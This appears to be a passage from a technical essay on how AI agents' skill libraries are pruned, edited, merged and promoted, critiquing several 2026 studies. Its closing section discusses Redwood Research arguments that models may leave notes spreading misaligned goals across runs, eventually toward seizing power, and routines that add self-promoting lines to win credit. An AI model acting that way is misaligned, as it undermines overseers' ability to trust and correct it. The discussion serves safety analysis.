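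The Curator never deletes a skill automatically. Archiving moves the skill to another folder, and the user can restore it with a command. The Curator counts a skill as used whenever it enters a conversation's prompt, whether or not it helps, so a hitchhiker like `tidy-sheet` would stay active indefinitely.

The choice between a 30-day and a 90-day limit would matter a great deal for `repair-totals`. Suppose the office agent needs it ten times a year at random moments. The chance that more than *d* days pass between one use and the next is then e^(−10d/365), which is 44% for 30 days and 8.5% for 90. The chance that ten gaps in a row stay under the limit is about 0.3% with the 30-day limit and 41% with the 90-day one. Real needs would cluster at the end of each quarter, which makes long gaps even more likely.

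The Curator exempts several groups of skills from this rule:

- skills that the user has pinned
- skills named in any scheduled job, even if the job is paused or disabled
- skills that the user wrote, or asked the agent to write during a conversation
- skills installed from the public hub
- skills that came with Hermes, unless the user chooses to include them

By default, the Curator manages only the skills the agent wrote during its own background reviews, plus any the user hands over. In an example from Nous Research, it manages 43 skills, while another 112 are outside its control.

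Pinning is a sensible remedy for the `repair-totals` problem, because a person can know that a routine matters before the record shows it. A pin prevents a skill from being deleted, but the agent can still edit its contents. Promoting a routine to a standing instruction that the model reads on every task would protect it similarly.

The exemption for scheduled jobs prevents a different failure, in which a monthly job runs after its skill is gone. But it also lets a job that someone paused and forgot protect a useless skill for years. If an agent could create scheduled jobs itself, a skill that included instructions to schedule it would gain the same protection and so perpetuate itself, though Nous Research describes no such case.

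### Retiring skills by their results

Other systems prune according to success and failure. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that a library without such a rule can gradually make an agent worse than it would be with no skills at all, a decline they call *library drift*. Their longer paper, *Ratchet* (2026), describes the system they built to prevent it.

Ratchet was tested on 100 short programming tasks, chosen at random from those that Claude Opus 4.7 had failed at least once in five attempts. Sixty tasks were for practice and 40 for testing. The model attempted all 100 in each of 100 rounds, choosing one skill or none for each task. When at least three recent practice failures had the same pattern, the model wrote a skill for avoiding it.

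Ratchet scores each skill as

(successes − failures) / trials.

It retires a skill that scores −0.10 or lower after at least 100 trials. It also caps active skills at 50 and removes the lowest-scoring one when a new skill would exceed the cap.

The success rate on the test tasks rose from 25.8% before the first skill to an average of 58.4% in the last ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues measure the gain as the average of the last ten rounds minus the average of the first ten, which was 0.328 over three runs. They then changed one part of the system at a time.

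| Version | Gain | Active skills at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.328 | 50 |
| Model never sees the skills | 0.002 | 42 |
| Closest skill always loaded | 0.077 | 42 |
| No guidance on writing skills | 0.187 | 50 |
| Harsh retirement | −0.019 | 2 |
| Similar failure labels not merged | 0.374 | 50 |
| New skills may repeat existing ones | 0.363 | 50 |
| Cap of 100 | 0.317 | 100 |
| Writing guidance updated every ten rounds | 0.372 | 50 |

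The skills clearly helped on these tasks, but the table supports less about pruning than Zhang and colleagues conclude. They never ran the system without retirement or without a cap, so the table doesn't show what happens to a library that nobody prunes. The version that gained 0.002 still wrote and retired skills but kept them from the model, so it shows only that unread skills don't help. Doubling the cap made little difference to the average gain, although the three runs then varied much more, from 0.172 to 0.440.

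The 40 test tasks also had some influence on the library. If the test score stayed well below its best level for five rounds in a row, Ratchet restored the library from the best round. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but any such restoration would have selected skills partly by their test results.

Ratchet was also tested with an agent that fixes bugs in real software. The success rate rose from 65% to 87%, but the higher figure is the average of each run's best round out of 20. With 60 test tasks, chance alone could put the best of 20 rounds as much as 11 points above the run's average. The experiment also had no control without skills.

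### Retiring skills too soon

The harsh version retired skills after 20 trials instead of 100 and raised the threshold from −0.10 to 0. By round 30, only two active skills were left. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to acting on too little evidence, but either change alone would have made the rule stricter.

The score equals 2q − 1, where q is the share of trials that succeed. The normal rule therefore retires a skill with a success rate of 45% or less, and the harsh rule retires one with 50% or less. The next table gives the chance that a skill fails its first check under each rule.

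| True success rate with the skill | Harsh rule, 20 trials | Normal rule, 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 59% | 18% |
| 60% | 24% | 0.2% |

For a skill that works half the time, reducing the trials to 20 without changing the threshold would raise the chance from 18% to 41%. Changing only the threshold would raise it to 54%. Both changes probably contributed to the collapse.

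Zhang and colleagues say that harsh retirement pushed the agent below its level without skills, but a gain of −0.019 doesn't establish this. The gain is the change from the first ten rounds to the last ten, and the agent may already have had some useful skills in those first rounds. If it improved early and then lost those skills, the gain would be negative even if it never did worse than an agent with no library. It is clearer that the agent missed the improvement of about 33 points that the full system achieved.

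The cap may also have removed skills before they had 100 trials. The model used a skill on about 73% of test tasks. If it used skills at the same rate during practice, the whole run contained about 7,300 uses, enough for at most 73 skills to reach 100 trials. But 89 skills left active use, so at least 16 must have left before reaching 100 trials, most likely because of the cap. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the cap, only 55 skills left active use, although the model wrote about as many skills as before. They don't describe a minimum number of trials before the cap can remove a skill.

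### Why a helpful skill can get a negative score

Suppose the model solves 25% of a group of tasks without help and 40% with a certain skill. In 100 trials, the skill succeeds 40 times and fails 60, so its score is (40 − 60)/100 = −0.20. Ratchet retires it, although it raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. Ratchet keeps a skill that has no effect if it is used on tasks the model solves 90% of the time without help, because its score is +0.80.

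This is the confounding by task difficulty that affects Memory Worth. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their retirement rule measures correlation and not causation.

Their experiment partly hid the problem because they excluded the tasks the model reliably solved. Ratchet could also replace lost skills, since it could write up to two new ones each round. The office agent has easy and hard files in the same library, and it might wait months for another chance to learn to repair totals.

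The error also undermines Zhang and colleagues' proof that the cap and the retirement rule together prevent average success from falling more than 0.35 below its level without skills. The proof assumes that the score is an unbiased estimate of how much a skill raises success compared with using no skill. But a skill that lowers success from 95% to 65% on easy tasks scores +0.30 and stays. The guarantee would also have ruled nothing out in their main experiment, because the success rate started at about 0.26 and couldn't have fallen by more than that.

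### Is the problem writing or pruning?

Zhang and colleagues began with SkillsBench, a benchmark for agent skills. They cite it as showing that skills curated by people raised the success rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills written by models did not raise it (0.0 points). They conclude that models write adequate skills and that the problem lies in maintaining the library.

The two figures don't separate those explanations, since skills that people curate may simply be better written. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that writing matters a lot. When they removed the guidance on how to write a skill, the gain fell from 0.328 to 0.187. That guidance told the model to name failures it had observed, include a specific final check, and avoid vague advice. Retirement may matter just as much, but they tested only a harsher version of it.

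*SkillBrew* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing deletion directly. Its system reruns tasks without each skill and uses the results to decide whether to keep, rewrite or remove it. On ALFWorld's household tasks, an agent that could only add skills succeeded 47.0% of the time. Letting it also remove skills raised this to 48.3%, letting it rewrite them instead raised it to 53.5%, and letting it do both raised it to 59.0%. Deletion on its own therefore made little difference, perhaps because many of the flagged skills were partly right and removing them discarded the correct parts too.

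### Protecting skills that have no substitute

SkillBrew also scores the library as a whole. Besides measured usefulness, it rewards diversity (skills whose descriptions differ) and what Hu and colleagues call coverage. When they chose libraries by usefulness alone, the agent succeeded on 45.8% of ALFWorld tasks, slightly less than when it kept every skill. Adding diversity and coverage raised this to 59.0%. They don't report how much results varied between runs, but the agent also did better on a shopping benchmark with all three measures.

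SkillBrew measures coverage by retrieval rather than by the range of problems that Smyth and Keane protected. It multiplies the share of available retrieval places that skills fill by the share of skills that the agent has retrieved at least once. If the agent retrieves nine of its ten skills during the evaluation, the second share is 0.9, and deleting the tenth raises it to 1. A sample of files without broken totals would therefore count against `repair-totals`, even if no other skill in the library could fix broken totals.

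*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) uses a rule closer to Smyth and Keane's. It retires a skill only if the agent seldom uses it successfully and the library also contains a duplicate. This rule would keep `repair-totals`, but it would also keep a useless skill that has no duplicate. SkillOps tries to repair skills that often fail, but a skill that does nothing on easy tasks rarely fails. Its automatic checks can also miss duplicates that are worded differently.

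When Song and colleagues turned retirement off, success on ALFWorld fell from 79.5% to 73.2%. The size of this drop is hard to explain, because the library had 200 skills and, by their account, libraries of that size contained only curated skills from SkillsBench, without the redundant copies added to larger ones. All the maintenance steps together, including retirement, improved seven other agents by 0 to 2.9 points.

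A library can also reduce the damage by making deletion reversible. Ratchet keeps records of retired skills so it could reinstate them later, and the Curator keeps archived skills until the user deletes them. But the hot stove effect still applies, because the agent no longer tries an archived routine.

One remedy would be to search the archive whenever the active library has nothing suitable. An archived `repair-totals` would then take up no space in the prompt in February, and the agent could still retrieve it for a broken report in March. This would work if the user wrote that the totals were wrong, but after a vaguer request, `tidy-sheet` would seem suitable and the agent would not search the archive.

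## Revision, merging and promotion: how routines change and leave descendants

Pruning can only select among the routines already in a library. New variation comes from the model, which writes, edits and merges routines, and each of these operations passes on something different.

| Operation | What the new routine takes over | What happens to the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Edit in place | Everything the edit leaves alone | The new version replaces it |
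| Branch | A full copy, plus some changes | It stays available |
| Merge | Whatever the model keeps from two or more routines | The merged routine replaces it |
| Write a new routine with old ones in view | Ideas, wording and mistakes, in no fixed proportion | It stays |
| Call an old routine from a new one | The old routine's behaviour, but no copy of its text | It stays, and the new routine depends on it |

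Editing a routine in place leaves it with a single successor, so the routine doesn't become more numerous however often the agent edits it. Branching is the closest match to reproduction because one parent can have several successors. Merging combines two or more parents into a single offspring.

A routine can also change when a new one is stored. *A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system in which the model reconsiders the most similar old notes each time a note is added. The model may rewrite their keywords, tags and descriptions, and the rewritten note replaces the original. A-MEM computes a note's embedding from these labels as well as from its content. If it recomputes the embedding after a rewrite, an old note can start to be retrieved for different requests although its content is the same. In the office agent's library, storing `split-names` might lead the model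 to tag `tidy-sheet` with "messy columns", and `tidy-sheet` would then become a candidate for more files.

### SELM: adding, editing and voting

*SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model add, edit, upvote, downvote and delete skills. Editing changes a skill's text, while voting changes only its confidence score, which affects whether the skill stays.

Each skill also has a utility score *u*, a running average of the results on tasks for which the agent retrieved it:

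u ← 0.6u + 0.4r̄,

where r̄ is the average result in the latest batch. When SELM ranks skills for a new task, utility gets 60% of the weight and relevance 40%. Like Memory Worth, the score favours skills for easy tasks. SELM reduces the problem somewhat by comparing only general skills and those from the task's own category.

After each batch, SELM uses one model call to analyse the runs in each category and another to turn the analyses into a short list of operations. It applies these to a copy of the library, tests the copy on separate tasks, and is supposed to keep the copy only if it scores higher than the current library. Skills with low utility or negative confidence go to a "graveyard". SELM blocks their names from being reused but not their contents, so the model could write much the same skill again under a new name.

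SELM had the best score in 22 of 24 comparisons with other methods. Hu and colleagues also tested it with parts removed on a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks, using Claude Opus 4.6.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No skills | 44.3% |
| Full system | 56.5% |
| No test before accepting changes | 42.5% |
| No utility score | 46.3% |
| No graveyard | 50.4% |
| No summaries of patterns across skills | 53.1% |

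Without the acceptance test, the agent did slightly worse than it did with no skills. The model evidently proposed both good and bad changes, and most of the benefit depended on rejecting the bad ones.

In the log of a run with a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, most of the turnover came from adding and removing skills rather than editing them. The model added nine skills, cast nine downvotes and made two edits, and three skills went to the graveyard. SELM's stated rule is to reject changes that bring no improvement, but in the first round the library grew from five skills to ten while its score stayed at 17.5%.

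### SkillVine: a family tree of libraries

If an edit overwrites the old version, an agent can't go back when the edit turns out badly. *SkillVine* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps every version of the library and records which version it came from. It tries an update to one line of versions, the trunk, on every batch of training tasks and accepts the update if accuracy on validation tasks rises. At each step, it also tries separate updates on two branches. If a branch's last update succeeded, the branch continues from that version. Otherwise, SkillVine picks an earlier version as the branch's new parent.

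One branch simply picks the most accurate version. The other uses the score

q + 0.08·√(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1)) + 0.5·C.

Here q is the version's accuracy, n is the number of offspring it has already produced, and N is the total for all versions. The middle term favours versions with few offspring, much like the exploration bonus in MEMOIR. C rewards a version for solving tasks that the trunk fails, and penalises it for failing tasks that the trunk solves:

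C = (share of the trunk's failures that it solves) − 1.6 × (share of the trunk's successes that it fails).

Suppose the trunk solves 28 of 40 validation tasks and has produced four of the eight offspring so far. An older version with no offspring solves 26, including four that the trunk fails. The trunk scores 0.70 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.75. The older version scores 0.65 + 0.12 − 0.005, or about 0.76, so SkillVine branches from it despite its lower accuracy.

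SkillVine had the best test score in nine of ten combinations of benchmark and model. On spreadsheet tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, it reached 71.5%, compared with 48.0% for a single line of updates. Some gains were tiny, such as the increase from 72.1% to 72.4% with Qwen3.8 Flash on a question-answering benchmark.

The best version came from a branch in all ten combinations, but branches produced at least twice as many candidates as the trunk, so this would often have happened simply because there were more of them. It is more informative that, in all ten combinations, SkillVine beat both a single line that chose the best of three candidates at every step and branching from randomly chosen parents. Some of its advantage over the single line may still come from extra testing, because when the trunk rejects a batch, SkillVine's branches apply their edits one at a time and test after each one.

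SkillVine meets Lewontin's conditions more clearly than most libraries do. Its versions differ, they resemble their parents, and the better ones tend to have more offspring. But each library reproduces as a whole, so a useless routine can survive by hitchhiking if the rest of its library does well. And because each version has only one parent, two good edits on different branches can't be combined unless the model makes one of them again. Asexual organisms have a similar problem, which biologists call clonal interference.

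### Edits with a purpose

As Godfrey-Smith noted, selection may explain less when variation is directed, and a model directs its edits at whatever went wrong.

How much the acceptance test matters depends on how often the edits help. Suppose every edit raises or lowers the success rate by two points. If half of the edits help, as with blind changes, accepting all of them gains nothing on average, while a perfect test that accepts only the helpful ones gains 1.0 point per proposed edit. If 60% of a model's edits help, accepting all of them gains 0.4 points per proposed edit and the perfect test gains 1.2, so the test still adds 0.8 of the 1.2 points. SELM's results are consistent with this, since its score fell by 14 points when Hu and colleagues removed the acceptance test. If models become much better at editing, more of the improvement will come from the edits themselves and less from the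 test.

Directed edits can also give a library traits that nobody selected for. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that attempt the same machine-learning task up to 100 times and store lessons as they go. In one version, the system merges a new skill with the closest existing one if the cosine similarity between their embeddings is at least 0.8. During merging, the model is prompted to remove problem-specific details and replace repeated fixed values with symbols, so merged skills will tend to become more general whether or not general skills work better. In terms of the Price equation, this change comes from changes to the routines themselves, not from differences in their survival.

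Merging removed useful details in some cases. One agent had stored a warning to preserve 32-bit precision in a graphics-chip program, with a note that the suggested approach was untested. The merged skill replaced the 32-bit requirement with an unfilled placeholder, "the required PRECISION contract", and omitted the note. In another run, a skill recorded exactly where an expression lacked a closing parenthesis. After three merges, only general advice about balancing parentheses remained. The same error recurred at attempt 79, and at attempt 80 the agent retrieved the merged skill, left the faulty expression unchanged and failed again.

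### Three kinds of drift

Shi, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-KD*, sorted such failures into three kinds. In their system, a weaker "student" model attempts a task, and if it fails, a stronger "teacher" attempts it too. The teacher compares the two runs and writes a rule for the student. The rule enters the library if the student succeeds when it retries the task, with up to three attempts to improve the rule.

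*Case-specific drift* happens when each edit adjusts a rule to suit the latest example. One rule about reading numbers from documents first changed to keep units, as in "10 mg", then to drop units already present in the question, and later again for currencies. Each edit was reasonable, but the model making it had no information about which earlier cases the rule had to cover.

In *skill-bloat drift*, the library fills with rules that are correct but too narrow to use again. Some of the spreadsheet rules referred to particular cells, such as P6:Q6. Such rules can still pass the acceptance test, because the student only has to repeat the task the rule came from.

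*Destructive-update drift* is the loss of useful content through a later edit. For example, one rule explained how to calculate a bonus that rises in steps with income. An edit prompted by a different failure shifted the rule towards general advice to write code that runs, and weakened the part about bonuses.

The remedy is to record every edit with its reason and a link to the runs that led to it. The model can then look up those runs before changing a rule. Across five benchmarks, the student scored 66.8% on average with this record and 58.7% without it. The libraries held 38 rules with the record, down from 85 without it.

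Shi and colleagues link the better score to a compact library, but the score rose more on the task where the library shrank less. With the record, the spreadsheet library shrank from 50 rules to 6, and the score rose from 14.6% to 24.3%. On mathematics questions the score doubled, from 27.4% to 54.8%, although the library shrank only from 5 rules to 4. There, the contents of the rules must have mattered more than their number. Each score comes from a single evaluation, and the mathematics test had only 124 questions.

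### Forced consolidation

Some agents rewrite their lessons after every task or batch, even when there is nothing new to learn. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this practice on puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, which require working out a rule from a few example grids and applying it to a new one. They started with 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then went through the correct solutions to those puzzles repeatedly, turning them into general lessons and updating the lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

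The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles the model failed, but the main text gives 54% as the share the model still solved. The fall from 100% probably also overstates the damage, because a model doesn't solve the same puzzle every time, so a set chosen for past success will tend to produce some failures on a second try. In a larger experiment that is easier to interpret, with ten runs on 33 puzzles, the model solved an average of 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. The drop after one round could be due to chance, but the further drop after ten rounds is far too large to be.

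To find out what does the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could see or do when it updated the library.

| How the model updates the library | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrites lessons in place | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, and sees the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but doesn't rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, and can't see the earlier ones | 70.0% |
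| Keeps the original cases and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Banning rewriting in place, which the paper calls the most damaging step, raised the score by 6.8 points. Hiding the earlier lessons as well raised it by another 20, so the influence of old lessons on new ones did more damage than rewriting. The model didn't copy or call the old lessons, but it may have repeated their mistakes or left out details they seemed to cover.

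The original cases worked best. When GPT-5.4 could choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate, it mostly kept cases and wrote few lessons, and it generally solved more puzzles than when it had to consolidate every time. Tam and colleagues found something similar for an agent's record of its own attempts. A short digest of each attempt, with the full record available on request, improved results by 8.6% on average, compared with 0.3% for a single running summary. But cases take up more space than lessons, so an agent that works for years can't keep putting all of them in the prompt.

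Stronger models seem to have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let four recent models manage their own memory with a general coding agent. GPT-5.5 solved 78% of test puzzles without memory, 80% at its best point and 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%. Some drop from the best score is inevitable, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

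### Large libraries that agents seldom reuse

An agent that doesn't combine related lessons may build a larger skill library but use it less. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 tasks in a row in each of five fields, such as law and finance. After each task, the agent received feedback and could create or modify skills. GPT-4o built a larger library than the newer GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. Guan and colleagues conclude that the weaker model saved fragments tied to single tasks instead of merging them into general procedures.

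With only two models, it is hard to separate the effect of library size from their other differences. GPT-4o may have reused its skills less because they were too narrow, because it overlooked them, or because it was worse at recognizing when one applied. Still, the result shows why the number of skills an agent has written is a poor measure of what it has learned. A library can grow quickly even when few of its routines are ever reused or leave descendants.

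Guan and colleagues also tested whether the library helped. In three of the fields, two stronger models worked through the same tasks with their earlier work and feedback still in view, either with or without a skill library. The average scores were 0.582 with the library and 0.585 without it, compared with 0.469 when the agent started afresh on every task. Nearly all of the improvement came from having the earlier work in view. On tasks that required an exact answer, the library raised the score in five of six comparisons and made no difference in the sixth. On open-ended questions, the agents usually did better without the library, perhaps because with it they followed old solutions too closely.

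### Promotion to a standing rule

Routines normally compete for a place in the prompt for each task. In one version of Tam and colleagues' system, a model reviews the library and nominates skills for promotion. The system adds each promoted skill to every later prompt as a standing rule and removes it from the list of skills that compete for retrieval.

The reviewing model is given counts of how often the agent picked each skill and how often the skill was in the prompt when an attempt set a new best score. Even a heavily used skill doesn't qualify unless it was in the prompt for at least one new best.

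This is a weak requirement, because a skill can be present when an attempt sets a new best without having contributed to it. After the first tenth of a run, about 10% of attempts set a new best, so a skill with no effect that the agent picked for ten attempts would have a 66% chance of being present for at least one new best. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the agent picked about seven skills per attempt, so a single new best could qualify all seven. The reviewing model can still reject a skill that meets the requirement, and is instructed to promote only rules that would help most of the remaining attempts.

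Promotion also makes a skill much harder to evaluate. Every attempt now includes it, so there are no attempts without it to compare against unless someone deliberately leaves it out.

Some rules outlasted the conditions they were written for. At attempt 15, one agent promoted advice on improving a LightGBM model, a common tool for tabular data. At attempt 30 it switched to a neural network, which produced all 14 of the later best scores, but the LightGBM rule stayed in the prompt. The rule probably did little harm beyond taking up space, since its wording limited it to LightGBM. In another run, a promoted rule no longer applied by attempt 20 but applied again at attempts 30 and 50, so removing it as soon as it became irrelevant would have been a mistake.

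Tam and colleagues compared promotion, merging and a rule that deletes any skill the agent hasn't picked for five attempts in a row. They tested each method separately against an agent that kept every skill, using three models on two benchmarks.

| Rule | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Delete after five attempts without use | 4.1% |
| Promote to a standing rule | 3.0% |
| Merge at a cosine of 0.8 or more | 2.2% |

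All three rules beat the unmanaged library in all six settings. The differences between the rules are small and reported without any measure of variation between runs, so their ranking is uncertain.

The five-attempt limit is very strict. On one benchmark, the agent with gpt-oss-120b ended with 31 skills under this rule and 312 without it. It could make only 35 picks in five attempts, at seven per attempt, so the library could hold little more than those skills and the newest ones. The limit suits an agent that keeps working on one task and starts a new library for the next, but the office agent would lose `repair-totals` within an hour or two of ordinary work.

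### How a routine shapes the ones that follow

A stored item affects its successors most broadly when the model uses it as a guide to writing them. Ratchet used such a guide and improved much less without it. SELM's summaries of patterns across skills are close to being a guide of this kind. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues, the agents used two supplied skills, one for creating skills and one for modifying them.

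A guide that the agent updates from its best-scoring routines can respond to what happens in the library, unlike a supplied guide, which stays the same. Suppose the office agent looks for what its successful routines have in common. `tidy-sheet` has the highest success rate of the established routines, so the agent might add "end by adding a line that confirms the file has been checked" to its guide. Every new routine would then include that step, which would keep spreading even if the agent later deleted `tidy-sheet`. This is close to Doolittle's idea of a song that outlasts its singers. A search for copies of `tidy-sheet` would not detect the spread of this step.

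Dependence is different because the later routine needs the earlier one to stay in the library, as `craftWoodenPlanks` needs `mineWoodLog` in Voyager. If the agent improves `mineWoodLog` or introduces a fault in it, the change affects every function that calls it.

An old routine becomes harder to replace as more routines call it. Suppose a dozen routines call `fix-dates`, and a better function returns its results in a different form. To switch, the agent would have to adjust all twelve callers. With a 5% chance of a mistake in each, there is a 46% chance of breaking at least one. With a single caller, the risk would be 5% for the same improvement. This form of lock-in doesn't depend on retrieval scores. The agent can avoid it by editing `fix-dates` in place and keeping the form of its results, so the callers don't need to change.

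Good building blocks ought to spread, so a long list of callers or imitators is no evidence that a routine is self-perpetuating. A reliable function for mining logs should end up inside many others, and sound advice about writing skills should shape every skill that follows.

A fair test would give the agent two date functions that work equally well and store one first. If new routines mostly call that one, its early arrival rather than its usefulness explains the difference. Repeating the test with the order reversed would rule out a preference for one function's name or style. A similar test for a writing guide would remove one piece of advice, let the agent build a new library, and compare how well it solves the same tasks with each library.

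If a library never deleted a routine that another one calls, it would keep building blocks such as `mineWoodLog`, but it would also keep two useless routines that call each other. Software that frees unused memory by counting references has the same problem. The usual solution is to start from the items in use, follow their references, and remove everything this search doesn't reach. In a skill library, the search would start from the routines that the agent still retrieves for tasks, plus any that a person has pinned.

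## Do stored routines come to favour their own survival?

A self-perpetuating routine, such as one of two useless routines that protect each other, can't persist until an agent writes it. Whether such routines take over a library therefore depends on both how often agents write them and how long they last.

### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose a library holds two equally useful kinds of routine. An ordinary routine has a 90% chance of surviving each round of pruning. A durable one has a 95% chance, perhaps because it adds a line that makes users trust its results. After 30 rounds, about 4% of the ordinary routines (0.90³⁰) and 21% of the durable ones (0.95³⁰) are left. If the library started with equal numbers of each, about 84% of the remaining routines are durable.

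But an agent normally keeps adding routines, and the result then depends on where the new ones come from. If the agent writes each one from scratch and 1% of them are durable, durable routines level off at about 2% of the library, because they last 20 rounds on average and the others last 10. If the agent fills each gap with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, the durable share rises from 1% to 5% after 30 rounds and to half after 85. In this example, durable routines become the majority only if new routines inherit their durability.

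A small difference in credit can also produce a large difference in survival. Suppose the office agent reviews each routine after every 20 files and deletes it if users accepted fewer than 17 of them. Users accept 85% of the files from one version of a routine and 90% from another, which cleans equally well but adds the line "cleaned and checked". The first version has a 65% chance of passing each review, and the second has an 87% chance. Their chances of surviving five reviews are 11% and 49%. This effect requires only that the model sometimes writes such lines, that they raise the score, and that there are enough reviews.

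### Notes that influence later runs

In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that some memories have a further advantage because the model has a reason to preserve them. Every run of a model starts with the same weights, but different tasks can bring out different dispositions. Most give the model no reason to write about them in its memory, but a disposition to influence later runs does. When the model writes a note about that disposition, later runs read it, and some act on it and may write similar notes. Mallen calls this memetic spread, after memes, ideas or habits that spread by imitation.

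Mallen describes a model that sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does little about this, but occasionally it leaves a note meant to make it care more about the issue in later runs. Over many runs, these notes could produce a goal strong enough to motivate the model to take power from the developer.

Tests before release could easily miss such a disposition. If it appears in one run in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that it would not appear in 100 test runs, but it would appear in about ten of 10,000 runs in normal use. Mallen adds that testers may be unable to recreate the long history of selection that shapes a memory in use.

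Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) argues that agents with memory will accumulate new beliefs and behaviours, so their alignment (roughly, how well their aims match what people want) can change after release. Mallen's later Redwood Research essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, extends this argument from which goals get into memory to which ones last. Mallen considers ambitious long-term goals "somewhat likely to win out in memetic conflict", because a goal such as scoring well on the current task gives a model less reason to protect its future influence.

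These essays are mostly about goals, while a skill library mostly holds procedures. But a procedure could have the same kind of advantage if its text included instructions for the agent to keep it, prefer it to others or include its advice in new routines.

### The behavioral selection model

In 2025, Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, a more general version of the idea. It predicts that a pattern in an AI system will gain influence if the behaviour it causes gets it selected. To predict how well a pattern will do, one works out which actions it would lead to and how much those actions would increase its later influence. They developed the model mainly for training, where rewards change an AI's weights. They also sketch a version for shared memory, but consider current discussion of that case speculative.

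By this reasoning, `tidy-sheet` gains influence both by improving files and by writing "cleaned and checked", but only improving the files helps with the task.

A routine can also benefit from pursuing something that is only correlated with being kept. For example, a routine that tells the agent to avoid complaints would do well in a library that favours routines whose files are accepted, even if the library doesn't count complaints.

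How common a pattern becomes depends on how common it was at the start, as well as on how well it suits the selection rule. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to updating a probability, where the result also depends on the starting point. In the copying example above, durable routines that started at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100 would need about 170 rounds to make up half the library, which is more than three years of weekly pruning. If a model almost never writes self-promoting routines, even fairly strong selection may have few to favour.

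### Why the effect might be small

Unlike nature, a library has a designer, who can choose rules for keeping routines that a routine's own effects can't influence. For example, the designer can delete routines by age, or score them against known correct answers on a fixed set of tasks, so that a routine can score higher only by helping the agent get more answers right.

In a small library, chance can also outweigh a modest advantage. At the survival rates above, a durable routine outlasts an ordinary one 66% of the time, the ordinary one lasts longer 31% of the time, and both disappear in the same round 3% of the time. Thirty weekly reviews take seven months, and the tasks or the model may change before then.

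Feedback from results should remove many useless routines. If a routine contains an instruction to use it for every task, an agent that follows the instruction will use it on unsuitable tasks, and its success rate will fall. But if a useful routine contains an extra sentence that earns it more credit, feedback won't remove that sentence, because the routine keeps succeeding.

A capable model might also notice that a sentence praising the file it appears in is not evidence of the file's quality, and ignore or delete that sentence. How often models do this probably depends on whether the sentence looks like self-promotion or ordinary documentation.

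On the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, a commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* expected selection among text memories to be "less intense and more benign" than reinforcement learning. The commenter gave several reasons:

- The weights stay fixed, which makes it hard for text to turn the model into a schemer (a model that hides its aims in order to gain power). The commenter doubted that even a deliberate search could find text that does this to current models.
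- Selecting memories for their long-term effects takes a long time. If each judgement takes six months, there are only two rounds a year, after which 81% of the ordinary routines and 90% of the durable ones in the earlier example would remain.
- Memories that spread quickly would crowd out those that pay off only after a long wait.

The commenter also argued that training and later use tend to favour similar faults, so if training hasn't made a model power-seeking, its memories are unlikely to. In the near term, the likely faults are those that training already produces, such as sloppy work and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

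A reply in the thread pointed out that a model's work in training has almost no effect beyond the current task, but in normal use it can affect projects that later runs will continue. Long-term aims may therefore arise more naturally in normal use. Another reply noted that if many copies of a model learn separately, at least one is more likely to go wrong and influence the others.

For text libraries, the commenter's reasons seem strong against notes that serve a secret long-term plan, but they are much weaker against a routine like `tidy-sheet`, which needs no long-term aim and would benefit from the short-term selection the commenter expects.

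### Blind selection and deliberate preservation

`tidy-sheet` could persist through blind selection, even if no part of the system aims to preserve it. Mallen worries more about deliberate preservation, in which a model writes or protects a note so that later runs will act on it. A single run can do this without any prior selection.

In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), Mallen suggests that a model could continue bad behaviour it sees in its context without planning to spread it. An agent that retrieves its own past records already tends to imitate them, including their mistakes, so this kind of spread needs no new ability.

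Agents also preserve notes on purpose because the notes are useful. If a client's financial year starts in April, the office agent should write that down and mark it as important.

One could test whether a note sustains itself by deleting it and running the agent again. If the model writes the same note again, the tendency to write it comes from the model's weights or its tasks, and deleting the note does not remove that tendency. If the note returns only when earlier runs have read it, the text is helping to cause its own copies. A note with a 90% chance of surviving each round would then spread if it caused more than one additional lasting copy every ten rounds.

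Some agents already have a place for such text. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), each skill has a notes file where the agent records lessons and observations as it works, and the system shows these notes whenever it loads the skill. They are meant for things like known failures and quirks of the input, which should make the skill more useful. But an agent could also write "worked well again, prefer this to the other date functions". Such a note wouldn't directly help retrieval, because it appears only after the skill is loaded. It could still affect whether the agent follows the skill in later runs, what it writes about the skill next, and whether it keeps the skill when reviewing the library.

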